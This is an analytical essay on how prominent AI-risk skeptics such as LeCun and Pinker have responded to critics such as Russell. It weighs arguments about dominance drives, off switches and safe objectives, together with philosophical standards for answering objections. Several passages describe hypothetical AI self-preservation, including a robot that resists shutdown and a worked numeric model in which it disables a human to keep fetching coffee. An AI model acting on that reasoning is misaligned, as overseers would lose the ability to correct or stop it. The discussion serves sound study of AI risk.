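# How prominent AI risk skeptics have responded to counterarguments

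## What do AI risk skeptics argue, and what do their critics reply?

AI risk skepticism is the view that artificial intelligence is very unlikely to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Many skeptics worry about other harms from AI, such as lost jobs, new weapons, and unfair decisions. They reject the scenario in which someone builds a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything (a superintelligence), the machine pursues a goal that people did not intend, and nobody manages to stop it.

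Alan Turing raised the risk from AI in a radio address in 1951, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines whose purposes only roughly match our own. Public debate grew after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014 and famous people outside the field, such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, gave similar warnings. A number of eminent researchers answered that the fear is based on a misunderstanding of intelligence. They often argue that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate, that people can switch off a dangerous machine, and that engineers will give machines safe objectives. Critics have published detailed replies to all three arguments.

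### The people

The skeptics include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind most current AI, and for years the chief AI scientist at Facebook. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, has written with him about AI risk. Steven Pinker is a Harvard psychologist who has written popular books on language, the mind and human progress. Oren Etzioni ran the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. Andrew Ng taught machine learning at Stanford and co-founded Google's deep-learning group. Rodney Brooks built robots at MIT and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blamed talk of superhuman AI on "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence" in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019).

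The skeptics' critics include Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's leading textbook, who debated AI risk with LeCun, Zador and others on Facebook in 2019. Yoshua Bengio, of the University of Montreal, and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with LeCun, but they disagree with him about the risk. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training, studies the safety of brain-like AI and has written long replies to LeCun.

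### Four terms

Stuart Russell's 2017 essay *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* describes the field's usual picture of an *agent* as something that perceives its surroundings and acts to achieve its objectives as fully as it can. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a chair leg, turns and keeps cleaning the floor is a simple agent.

An *objective function* is the quantity that engineers build a system to maximize or minimize. For a phone's route planner, it might be travel time. Such a planner will send traffic past a primary school to save thirty seconds unless engineers include the school in the objective function.

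*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A familiar failure is a social media feed that shows people whatever keeps them clicking, when they opened it for news of their friends.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different final goals give agents the same intermediate aims. A would-be surgeon and a would-be pianist want different careers, but both want to stay healthy and have enough money for rent. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, applied the idea to machines in 2008. A machine can't achieve its goal, whatever that goal is, once someone has switched it off. Russell's usual example is a robot that fetches coffee. The robot doesn't value its survival for its own sake, but it has a reason to avoid being switched off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

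### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

The dominance argument runs as follows.

1. An agent seeks power over others only if something has given it a drive for power.
2. In humans, natural selection supplied that drive.
3. AI systems do not descend from natural selection, and engineers have no reason to install the drive.
4. So an AI system, however intelligent, will not seek power over people.

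Pinker made a version of this argument in spring 2018 in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He observed that jet planes fly better than eagles, yet nobody expects them to swoop down and carry off cattle. LeCun and Zador developed the argument more fully in September 2019 in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argue that people conflate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social status. Other intelligent animals don't fit this pattern. Orangutans live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, though males of both species fight over mates. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance is linked more closely to testosterone than to intelligence.

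Critics can grant nearly all of this, but they dispute premise 1. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell replied in October 2019 that it doesn't matter whether anyone designs a machine to seek survival or resources, because a capable machine will pursue both as subgoals of whatever objective it has.

Pinker and Bostrom agree that intelligence does not determine goals. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," Pinker writes, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Pinker infers that a brilliant machine need not want power, while Bostrom and Russell infer that it need not want anything people would approve of. Bostrom and Russell add that power would help it achieve most goals it might have. The elephant example does not address this point about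 power, because Russell's reply does not rely on inherited drives.

He overstates the point, though, by writing as if any objective would produce these subgoals in any machine. A chess program that can only move pieces cannot guard its power supply, even if doing so would help it. Instrumental convergence is a tendency, and its strength depends on the system's objective, how far ahead it plans and what it can do.

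### The off switch

1. Every AI system runs on hardware and electricity that people control.
2. People will notice in time when a system becomes dangerous.
3. The system will not prevent people from switching it off.
4. So people can stop a dangerous system before it does irreparable harm.

Roman Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, calls the claim that people could simply turn off a dangerous AI a very common argument, and cites a March 2015 article by Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, as an example. Pinker points to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which an astronaut uses a screwdriver to disable the computer HAL after it attacks the crew. He advises against building a malevolent computer that is always on and tamper-proof. Turing mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" in 1951, though Russell reads him as having little faith in it.

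Critics mostly attack premise 3. Russell answers that a superintelligent machine will have thought of the off switch and taken steps to prevent its use, because the machine will fail at its task if someone presses it. He compares the hope of switching it off to the hope of beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, "just by putting stones on the right squares." The comparison holds only if the machine already outclasses people in the contest over the switch, which Pinker denies. He says that without human cooperation, such a system would remain "an impotent brain in a vat."

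Yampolskiy instead argues that "just turn it off" does not get rid of computer viruses, which are malicious programs of very low ability, so his reply does not assume superintelligence. It counters premise 1, because a virus survives by running in many copies on machines that no single person controls. The reply is weaker for a system that can run only in a few guarded data centers.

The off-switch argument also relies on the dominance argument, because premise 3 almost follows if a machine has no reason to resist being switched off. If Russell is right about subgoals, both arguments are weaker. Researchers have used a small mathematical model called the off-switch game to study the separate question of whether engineers could design a machine that accepts being switched off.

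### Safe objectives

1. AI systems pursue the objectives that engineers give them.
2. Anyone able to build a very powerful system is also able to give it an objective with safeguards, and to correct the objective if it misfires.
3. No competent engineer would leave the safeguards out.
4. So very powerful systems will have safe objectives.

In his 2018 article, Pinker called the disaster scenarios self-refuting because they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI yet "so moronic that they would give it control of the universe" without testing it. LeCun similarly argued, in a Facebook post that Yampolskiy quotes, that the builders would have to be both extremely talented engineers and "extremely stupid and careless."

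Critics dispute premise 2 because making a machine good at reaching objectives is a different skill from writing down everything people care about. Russell argues that AI as a discipline has worked on the first and simply assumed that somebody else will supply the objective. He compares writing enforceable restrictions to drafting tax law without loopholes when the tax evaders are superintelligent. He thinks this kind of failure has already happened, since able engineers at large firms built feeds that maximize clicks. A skeptic may answer that a firm can rewrite its objective once the damage shows. That is a fair answer for a feed, but whether it also applies to a system that could resist the rewriting depends on the dispute about the off switch.

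Pinker and Brooks add that a sufficiently intelligent machine would understand what people meant. Brooks holds that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell agrees that the machine might understand perfectly well, but replies that nothing in its objective would make it care. Pinker's own distinction between knowing and wanting supports Russell's reply, since it implies that intelligence no more gives a machine the wish to oblige people than the wish to dominate them.

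### Doubt about dates, doubt about danger

Much AI skepticism concerns timing. Ng said that worrying about superintelligence is like worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars." In 2016 Etzioni surveyed AI researchers on when superintelligence would arrive, treated anything more than 25 years off as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that the experts did not see a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that by this reasoning even Russell and Bostrom would count as unworried. They added that Etzioni's headline could as easily have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

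They had a point, because a person can hold either doubt without the other. Russell wrote in 2017 that "we are still far from human-level AI," and that nobody knew how to make a machine invent a concept such as the electron. He still thought the danger was serious. He argued that if astronomers found an asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years, the time to start work would depend on how long a defense takes to build.

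Only the doubt about danger matters in what follows, because a researcher can shorten a forecast from fifty years to ten without reconsidering any of the arguments, and the replies to the three arguments don't involve dates. Skeptics often mix doubts about danger with doubts about timing. Ng's Mars remark, for example, implies both that the problem is remote and that it would be easy to manage, so someone challenged on one claim can fall back on the other.

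### Which objections recur

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted about thirty-five objections into six groups: priorities, technical matters, AI safety, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The dominance and off-switch arguments each have an entry under technical matters. Several entries are versions of the safe-objectives argument: people can reprogram an AI they dislike, a capable AI will not make dumb mistakes, and ordinary research will solve the problem along the way. One entry goes back to July 2013, when the blogger Alexander Kruel argued that products that misread their users would not survive development and the market. Because these versions differ, a reply to one may not answer the others.

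Two years later, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) regrouped the objections under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion" and "We Are Unsure About Something, Thus Don't Worry." Both surveys begin with objections that the danger is too far off.

Both surveys were written by critics of the skeptics and reflect their views. Yampolskiy compares risk denial to climate denial, proposes "countermeasures," and acknowledges that as a safety researcher he would benefit if his field flourished. The 2023 survey classifies arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved," which leaves no category for an argument that might be right. It also shares an author and some passages with the earlier survey, so it is hardly an independent assessment. The rebuttals are brief, and Yampolskiy answers LeCun's argument about drives with a single sentence that refers to Omohundro. Although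 the surveys are good evidence that these objections circulate widely, they do little to establish that the objections are wrong.

### Russell's catalogue

Russell's 2017 essay lists more than a dozen objections, mostly without naming who made them, and answers some in a single line. He replied to "we can just switch it off" with "As if a superintelligent entity would never think of that." In *Human Compatible* (2019), he devoted a chapter, "The Not-So-Great Debate," to the objections and sorted them into denial, deflection and the instant fix. The magazine version of the chapter names Ng, Etzioni, Pinker, LeCun and Brooks and quotes most of them.

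Stuart Russell usually tries to show that an objection would prove too much. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had argued that "smarter than humans" means nothing because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that "smarter than a chimpanzee" would then mean nothing too, since chimpanzees probably beat humans at some tests of short-term memory, yet humans still have power over chimpanzees. Steven Pinker trusts in the safety culture of advanced societies. Russell answers that an effective safety culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong.

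Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) praised all this and quoted Russell's verdict that he had "yet to see" a reasonable objection to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would pose a serious risk. That verdict partly reflects which objections he chose to address. One section of his book, "Instantly Regrettable Remarks," collects remarks by unnamed AI researchers, such as that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. That objection is easy to refute, but refuting it does not answer LeCun's or Pinker's arguments.

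Russell proposes that engineers stop giving machines fixed objectives. Instead, a machine should aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do. He and LeCun both expect that engineers can give machines safe objectives, but they disagree over whether ordinary engineering practice will be enough. Russell's plan has gaps. A robot that learns that its owner values paperclips at 80 cents will go wrong if the true figure is 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If it never considered that possibility, no amount of learning will correct the mistake. According to Slate Star Codex, Russell concedes that there is "no working example" of a system that handles this.

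### Where the argument takes place

Little of this debate appeared in journals. LeCun and Zador published on *Scientific American*'s blog network, Pinker adapted a trade book for a magazine, Mitchell wrote an op-ed, and LeCun made his remark about careless engineers on Facebook. Yampolskiy's sources for the skeptical side include some journal articles and conference papers, but also blog posts, a comment thread and a talk at a web developers' meeting. Swoboda and co-authors, who later analyzed popular arguments against existential risk from AI, also found scholarly skepticism rare. The critics can cite somewhat more formal work, such as Omohundro's 2008 conference paper, but Russell made much of his case in the same kind of magazine as his opponents. An op-ed writer has perhaps a thousand words and no referee who can insist on an answer to Omohundro, so leaving a rebuttal out of a column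 is weak evidence about whether the writer has an answer to it.

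## What counts as responding to a counterargument?

Judging the skeptics fairly requires a way to classify their responses and a standard of evidence for claiming that a skeptic did not respond.

### Six outcomes

An engineer argues that a bridge is safe because no load on it exceeds ten tonnes. A critic replies that a strong wind can bring down an empty bridge. The engineer might then do any of six things.

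| Outcome | What the proponent does | The engineer's second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Concession | Says that the argument, or one of its premises, was wrong | "I forgot about wind. The weight limit doesn't show that the bridge is safe." |
| Revision | Keeps the conclusion but changes a premise or narrows the claim | "The bridge is safe as long as the police close it in gales." |
| Defense | Gives a new reason why the rebuttal fails | "The bridge stands in a deep gorge, and the worst gust in forty years had a fifth of the force it can take." |
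| Change of ground | Drops the challenged argument and supports the same conclusion with another | "My firm has built sixty bridges, and all of them are still up." |
| Restatement | Repeats the argument without addressing a rebuttal known to him or her | "No load exceeds ten tonnes, so the bridge is safe." |
| Silence | Does not return to the argument in public | She gives no second answer. |

It is sometimes hard to tell whether someone is defending an argument or switching to a different one. Suppose a critic says wind will bring down a bridge, and the engineer replies that her firm's sixty other bridges are still standing. If those bridges are all in sheltered valleys, her reply doesn't address the critic's objection. If several are on windier sites than this one, they are a reason to think this bridge will withstand the wind too, so she is defending her argument. It helps to ask whether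 the new reason would reassure someone who worried only about wind.

A response can also combine concession and revision. If an engineer quietly adds that the bridge closes in gales, she has revised her argument. If she also says that the critic was right about wind, she has conceded a premise, though she may still believe, correctly, that the bridge is safe.

The six outcomes are not a ranking, since a defense can be weak and a restated argument can be sound. If the critic had warned about collisions with whales, the engineer would have lost nothing by ignoring him. Each outcome describes what someone did with one argument at one time, so the same skeptic may concede one argument and restate another.

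In *More on Arguers and Their Dialectical Obligations*, the philosopher Ralph Johnson (2001) gives a similar list of what can follow when an argument meets strong criticism: the arguer repairs the defect, finds a new argument, gives up the position, or shows that the argument withstands the criticism. His list omits restatement and silence because he is describing people who deal with the criticism. He thinks every one of these responses is progress, even switching arguments, since a bad argument has gone out of use. But switching is progress only if the bad argument stays out of use. An engineer who cites her sixty bridges to the critic on Monday, then goes back to citing the ten-tonne limit to a newspaper on Friday, has only avoided the criticism.

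### What it takes to show a restatement

It is easy to accuse someone of ignoring a rebuttal. The accusation needs four pieces of evidence.

1. Someone published a specific rebuttal. "Engineers are always overconfident" gives the engineer nothing to answer. Russell's point that a machine would seek power as a subgoal does qualify, because it disputes a particular premise.
2. The proponent knew of it. A rebuttal's fame is not proof, since nobody reads everything. Good proof would be that the proponent quoted the rebuttal, replied in the same thread or shared a stage with the critic. The Facebook debate of 2019 is valuable for this reason.
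3. The proponent had a later occasion to answer. Pinker's magazine article of 2018, for example, cannot have ignored Russell's *Human Compatible*, which came out in 2019. Publication dates can mislead here, because an author may finish a book chapter a year before anyone can buy it.
4. The full text survives. Yampolskiy's survey quotes LeCun's remark about "extremely stupid and careless" engineers, but a quotation in a critic's survey can't show what LeCun wrote in the next paragraph.

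Without all four, one can say only that the person repeated the argument. Showing that someone never responded is harder, because it requires a claim about everything they have said in public, which a single overlooked podcast interview could disprove.

### How interviews distort the record

Reporters keep asking famous researchers the same question, because each reporter has readers who haven't heard the answer. A skeptic who makes the same argument in ten interviews may therefore have been answering the same question from ten reporters who never mentioned the critics, even though the repetition looks like a refusal to engage with them. More famous skeptics will have more of these interviews.

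Editing can also make a response to a critic look like a restatement. Suppose the engineer tells a newspaper, "No load exceeds ten tonnes, and we've tested the deck in a wind tunnel, though I'd like another winter's readings from the north tower." The newspaper prints only the first five words. She defended her claim and honestly qualified it, but readers see only the claim repeated. Such errors mostly make people look less responsive than they were, because trimming a quotation is much more likely to remove an answer to a critic than to add one.

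Scholars make similar cuts themselves. Johnson quotes his fellow philosopher J. Anthony Blair, who observed that the provisos and replies to objections needed in a journal article would only confuse students in an introductory class. A researcher talking to a reporter has much the same reason to leave them out.

People also think less well on the spot. Trudy Govier (1997), in *Arguing Forever?*, describes the psychologist Deanna Kuhn's interviews with 160 people aged 14 to 70 about the causes of unemployment, failure at school and ex-prisoners' return to crime. Between thirty and forty percent could not describe a position other than their own, and half could not state an objection to their own view. One said that opponents would have "every argument in the book" and "still would not persuade me." This is discouraging, as Govier says, but some of those people might have thought of an objection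 later. They were also not specialists, so the figures are weak evidence about eminent scientists. The figures do suggest that people often fail to engage with objections even when they aren't trying to evade them.

An interview can also supply the best evidence. If the interviewer reads out a specific rebuttal and publishes the whole transcript, the exchange meets all four conditions. Debates, long transcripts and signed articles therefore deserve far more weight than quotations in news stories. The same caution applies to the skeptics' critics, who also repeat themselves. Russell has used his example of the coffee-fetching robot many times, but this does not show that he has no answer to his opponents.

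### Longino's conditions for objectivity

Some philosophers have asked how a whole community must treat criticism for its conclusions to count as knowledge. Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, starts from the observation that data alone never settle a theory. For instance, a correlation between a hormone and a behavior is evidence that the hormone causes the behavior only if one assumes that hormones regulate such processes and are not by-products of them. LeCun and Zador's elephant example depends on the same kind of assumption. It is evidence about machines only if a machine's pursuit of power would have to come from the same source as an animal's.

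Longino argues that people who share an assumption seldom notice it, so someone with a different point of view has to expose it. She concludes that objectivity depends on how a community handles criticism. Her *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996) sets four conditions.

1. Venues: the community has publicly recognized forums for criticizing evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning.
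2. Uptake: its beliefs and theories change over time in response to that criticism.
3. Public standards: it judges claims by standards that anyone can apply, including outsiders, and that are themselves open to criticism.
4. Equality of intellectual authority: it reaches consensus through argument in which all relevant perspectives take part, and not through political or economic power.

She later called the last condition "tempered" equality. She thinks people's authority on a question can depend on their training and past record, but she wants a community to have a better reason for ignoring a perspective than who holds it.

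The debate about AI risk met these conditions poorly in the 2010s. Little of it took place in recognized forums, and the two sides lacked shared standards for judging claims about machines that nobody had built.

### What uptake requires

Longino insists that a community "must not merely tolerate dissent." Her later essay *How Values Can Be Good for Science* explains uptake of criticism as "response and change." If bridge designers give a critic who warns about wind a conference slot every year, applaud him, and go on designing for weight alone, they have a venue for criticism but no uptake.

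Taken literally, that condition would be too strong, because a community whose critics are all mistaken would fail it for rightly keeping its views. *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002, last revised 2025), Longino's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has a better formulation. It requires the distribution of beliefs in the community to change over time in a way that is sensitive to the criticism. A community can meet this condition and still reject bad criticism, as long as good criticism would have changed its beliefs.

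The change can also be small. Longino requires people to abandon an assumption only if it conflicts with agreed data or with their other assumptions, values or goals. If it has merely been shown to lack firm support, they need only admit that it could be wrong and "withdraw excessive confidence." By this standard, a skeptic who moves from calling the danger absurd to calling it unlikely has taken up some criticism, even though he still thinks the machines will be safe. Of the six outcomes, this would be a revision, because he has narrowed his claim.

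However, a change does not by itself show that a counterargument caused it. If the engineer braces her bridge against wind because the insurer demands it, the critic has not persuaded her. A researcher who starts to worry after using a powerful new model has responded to evidence, but may not have responded to Russell. People's own accounts of what changed their minds are useful, though not always reliable.

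A community's beliefs can even change without anyone changing their mind. If older engineers who ignored wind retire, and younger ones who learned about it as students replace them, the community passes a test that none of its original members would have passed.

### Does the standard apply to one person?

That possibility makes it risky to use Longino's conditions to judge individual skeptics. Philosophers disagree about how open-minded her theory requires individuals to be. Justin Biddle argues that it presupposes people who are completely open to any criticism. Such people, he says, could criticize their own beliefs alone and wouldn't need a community. Jaana Eigi (2015), in *On the Social Nature of Objectivity*, replies that even they would need a community for criticism that maintains objectivity, and she doubts his interpretation of Longino. If Biddle is right, a stubborn skeptic falls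 short of what the theory assumes about everyone, but if he has misread Longino, her theory may allow for such a person.

A stubborn member may even help a scientific community. The encyclopedia entry describes Philip Kitcher's argument that if every scientist follows the most promising strategy, the community will miss any solution that lies elsewhere. In Kitcher's model, scientists decide whether to try an unorthodox approach by weighing its chance of success, how many colleagues are pursuing each approach, and the reward for being right. Some will rationally choose an approach that is unlikely to succeed, even if they want credit more than truth, and science can benefit.

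Miriam Solomon goes further and argues that a community can be rational while some of its members are not. In her view, people who cling to a theory because it explains their own data keep everyone else from forgetting those data. Kevin Zollman simulated communities in which every researcher talks to all the others and communities in which each talks to only two neighbors. The communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the right hypothesis. He suggests that doctors gave up the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers too early because the rival theory, that acid causes them, spread too fast. But Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner found that the benefit of having fewer connections nearly disappears in larger communities, or when one hypothesis is much more likely than the other to succeed.

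This is a good defense of a scientist who keeps working on an unpopular idea. It is a weaker defense of one who keeps telling the public not to worry, because an interview tests nothing and produces no data. Solomon also thinks a community should keep a theory only if it has empirical successes that no rival can match. In 2018 neither the skeptics nor their critics could point to such successes with superintelligent machines, because no such machines existed. And she wants biases to be suitably distributed across the community, so one person's obstinacy is useful only if others lean the other way.

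In her lecture slides *Scientific Disagreements*, Dunja Šešelja (2026) separates the choice of whether to hold firm or weaken one's own belief when a colleague disagrees from the choice of whether to tolerate, engage or ignore that colleague. The two are easy to confuse, but a skeptic can hold firm and still answer Russell line by line. The evidence of a failure to respond is therefore a missing answer rather than an unchanged mind alone.

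In the encyclopedia entry, Longino writes that participants who do not engage with criticism or respond to it can lose their equal standing. Those who lose it have less claim on other people's attention, though they may still be right.

### How far does the duty to answer go?

Johnson holds that anyone who makes an argument has a duty, other things being equal, to respond to every relevant objection and criticism, in proportion to its power to undermine the argument. He defends this duty partly as a matter of courtesy, but mainly because arguments are meant to persuade people rationally, and an audience that has heard an objection is right to withhold its agreement until it hears the reply. The duty is conditional, because people can leave the discussion if they no longer want to take part.

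The rule sets an order of priority for responses. Detailed negative assessments of the argument come first, then reasoned criticisms of particular steps, then objections raised with little support. Independently developed rival positions come lower, because they are less closely aimed at the argument and take more work to answer. Praise and requests for clarification come last. On this scheme, LeCun should answer Russell's article, which quotes him and disputes his premise, before he answers the whole of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

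Johnson also accepts several limits on the duty to respond. People can't answer objections they couldn't be expected to know about, a conference paper has less room than a book, and some people have too many critics to answer. The philosopher John Searle once told Johnson in an email that answering everyone would leave him no time for anything else, and Martin Luther King said much the same about his mail. Johnson advises people in that position to answer the most threatening criticism, not the easiest or the most interesting. *Responding To Objections*, a 2006 conference paper, gives Searle as a clear case of failing in this duty because of his treatment of Cohen's detailed 1964 attack on a basic doctrine of Searle's theory of language. By Johnson's rule, lack of time is a poor excuse for leaving out such a critic.

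Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, whom Johnson quotes, add two exceptions. Arguers need not defend a claim again to the same opponent if nothing has changed since the last time, and they need not debate someone who refuses to accept any rules or starting points. The first exception affects how one classifies a repeated argument. If the engineer published a full answer about wind in 2015 and mentioned only the ten-tonne limit in 2020, her 2015 answer still counts as her defense until the critic says something new. Someone who searched only from 2020 onward would wrongly classify her later reply as a restatement.

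Some philosophers think that Johnson asks too much. Govier sympathizes with his aims, because having to answer objections makes people consider views other than their own. But she considers it unrealistic to expect arguers to answer every objection and every rival position, so they have to choose which ones deserve a reply. Scott Aikin, in *Why the Dialectical Tier is an Epistemic Animal*, defends the duty to answer objections against its leading critics by treating it as a requirement of knowledge. This explains why the engineer needs an answer about wind. If she cannot say why it is no danger, she does not yet know that her bridge is safe, whether or not politeness requires her to answer the critic.

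It is less clear that she has to give the answer herself, since a colleague who knows more about wind might give a better one. If one skeptic answers Russell well, others who make the same argument can rely on that answer, although they should say so.

A skeptic may also refuse to engage because they think engaging does harm. Rory Aird (2025), in *On the Perils of Engaging*, argues that philosophers have neglected the risk to third parties who watch someone debate, say, a climate change denier. They may conclude that the question is more open than it is. Immaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann consider it misguided and dangerous to target scientific dissent that seems problematic. Erin Nash, in *In defense of “targeting” some dissent about science*, replies that targeting it is sometimes the best choice, because leaving it alone is dangerous too.

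These arguments are hard to apply to AI because each side can cast the other as the harmful dissenters. Yampolskiy does so with his comparison to climate denial, and a skeptic could equally say that debating doom on television frightens people for no reason. Longino's standards don't resolve this. Under them, a community need not answer criticism that is irrelevant to its goals, but that exemption is too convenient if the people being criticized decide what is relevant. Someone who declines to debate on such grounds should at least explain once, in public, why the objection does not deserve a reply.

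### Who has to prove what?

Many exchanges about AI risk stall because the two sides disagree about who bears the burden of proof. A skeptic who thinks critics must show that AI is dangerous will regard "you haven't shown it" as a complete reply, but it will seem evasive to a critic who thinks builders must show that AI is safe.

The precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on those who say that a product or practice is safe. Carl Cranor defends the principle only for certain decisions. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists should consider the consequences of a mistake when they decide how much evidence to demand. Applied to AI, Rudner's point favors the skeptics' critics, since a false reassurance about extinction would be the worst mistake. A skeptic can answer that false alarms also do harm, such as delaying medicines, and that if we ignored this harm, a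 large enough imagined disaster would justify almost any precaution.

The bridge case oversimplifies the burden of proof. The engineer built the bridge and wants people to drive over it, so most of us would expect her to show that it is safe. LeCun, who spent years building AI at a large company, is in a somewhat similar position. Pinker, a psychologist, is more like a neighbor who has heard that the bridge will fall and doubts it.

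Johnson's duty still applies to Pinker and LeCun. A person who says only "I'm not convinced" has made no argument and can wait for the critics to make a better case. But Pinker and LeCun gave reasons why a machine would not seek power, and they are responsible for defending those reasons regardless of who bears the burden of proof on the larger question.

### Repeating an argument to a new audience

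If a skeptic knows of a rebuttal but gives the old argument to a new audience without mentioning it, there is a good case that he has done nothing wrong. He thinks the argument is correct and the rebuttal weak, and his listeners have heard neither. To answer the rebuttal, he would first have to explain it, which might take up a whole five-minute interview and leave them understanding his argument less well. Nobody accuses lecturers of ignoring last year's questions when they teach the same material again. Repeating an argument doesn't make it less true, and Russell and Pinker both repeat theirs, so an objection to repetition alone would apply to both.

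I find most of this convincing when the skeptic has answered the rebuttal somewhere listeners could find it, or could answer it if asked.

A skeptic who hasn't answered a counterargument anywhere has a weaker case for leaving it out when addressing a new audience. The engineer might, for example, speak at a town meeting with the critic's report on wind in hand. Her listeners will decide whether to drive across the bridge, and they don't know what to ask. She could tell them in one sentence that another engineer is worried about wind, and in a second why she is not. If she can't explain why she isn't worried, having a new audience is no excuse for leaving out the other engineer's concern.

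## Did the argument about dominance change after critics answered it?

Yann LeCun has argued for about ten years that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. In 2019 he defended the claim in a written debate with Stuart Russell that other researchers joined, so readers can compare what he said before, during and after a specific rebuttal.

### Two arguments before 2019

In early 2016 LeCun wrote on Facebook that an AI apocalypse was extremely unlikely, in a post he put between tags marking it as "not being really serious." *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reprinted the post in full. The post does not mention drives. LeCun wrote that a robot takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes and no regard for safety, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off. He added that if someone did build a malevolent general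 AI, other people could build a narrow AI whose only purpose was to destroy it. Given equal computing power, he argued, the narrow AI would win because the general AI would have to use some of its resources to take over the world.

Luke Muehlhauser had run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies these risks. He assumed that LeCun was joking only about the narrow AI, and answered the rest. He wrote that nobody he knew was worried about malevolence, and that they were worried instead about instrumental goals that harm people incidentally. He quoted Russell's remark that a system optimizing only some of the variables will often push the others to extreme values. For example, a heating controller programmed only to keep the living room at 70 degrees and burn as little gas as possible may let the baby's bedroom fall to 45. Nothing shows that LeCun read this reply, so his silence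 about it proves little.

LeCun made a different argument to the BBC, saying there would be no Terminator because engineers would not build robots with human drives such as hunger, power, reproduction and self-preservation. Steven Pinker was making a similar point. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes his complaint that such fears project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

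Russell answered the BBC remark in Maureen Dowd's Vanity Fair article about Elon Musk and AI (see Fortune 2017), calling LeCun's claim "simply and mathematically false." He argued that "any goal whatsoever" gives a machine a reason to preserve itself, using his example of the coffee-fetching robot. He added that people had explained this to LeCun "in very simple terms."

By 2017, LeCun had said both that machines would lack the drive to dominate and that competent engineers would build in safeguards. Russell's objection weakens the first claim much more than the second.

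### The article and the complaint beneath it

In their September 2019 article for Scientific American, LeCun and Anthony Zador rely mainly on the claim about drives. They discuss HAL and Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001* and *The Terminator*, before the elephants and orangutans. They dismiss as a science-fiction trope the idea that a sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive. This idea is close to Russell's conclusion, but they give none of his reasons for it.

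They expect AI systems to lack a survival instinct because these systems never evolved, but evolution is only one possible source of a tendency to survive.

LeCun and Zador do say that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it," and they mention Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. These two sentences repeat the argument about brakes. Asimov, though, based many of his plots on ways his laws could go wrong.

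LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Elliot Olds commented that the worry about AI seeking power rests on instrumental convergence. His example was an AI told to make as much money as possible in the stock market, which would resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it making money. Olds said LeCun had often written about why people shouldn't worry, but added, "I've never seen you address this point directly." That was a fair criticism of the article, though the 2016 post had at least proposed safeguards. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* contains the rest of the exchange.

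### The coffee robot in numbers

Russell joined in with a mathematical version of his objection. He described a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent's actions lead to new situations with fixed probabilities and some situations carry a reward. In his example, the only reward is for fetching the coffee. A human has some probability, "however small," of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell said that the best plan must include pressing the button, and that this requires no hatred or survival instinct.

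Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human switches the robot off with probability 0.1. A robot that goes straight for the coffee gets 0.9 on average. Pressing the button to disable the human first removes that risk but delays the coffee by one step. If a one-step delay reduces the reward's value to the robot by 5 percent, pressing the button yields 0.95, so the robot presses it.

| Chance that the human switches the robot off | Penalty for disabling the human | Value of going straight | Value of disabling first | Better plan |
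|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | none | 0.90 | 0.95 | Disable the human |
| 0.02 | none | 0.98 | 0.95 | Go straight |
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.89 | Go straight |

When the chance of a switch-off is 0.02, the robot leaves the human alone, because it would lose more by taking the detour than by accepting the risk. It presses the button only when that chance is larger than the loss from the detour (0.05 here) plus any penalty. So "however small" is true only if the robot loses nothing by disabling the human. Russell may have meant a model in which that holds, and he would be right about that model. Outside a model, a detour usually involves some loss.

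The last row of the table shows a simple version of LeCun's answer. Any penalty above 0.05 reverses the first result. A penalty of 1 would protect the human no matter how likely a switch-off was, because the coffee is never worth more than 1.

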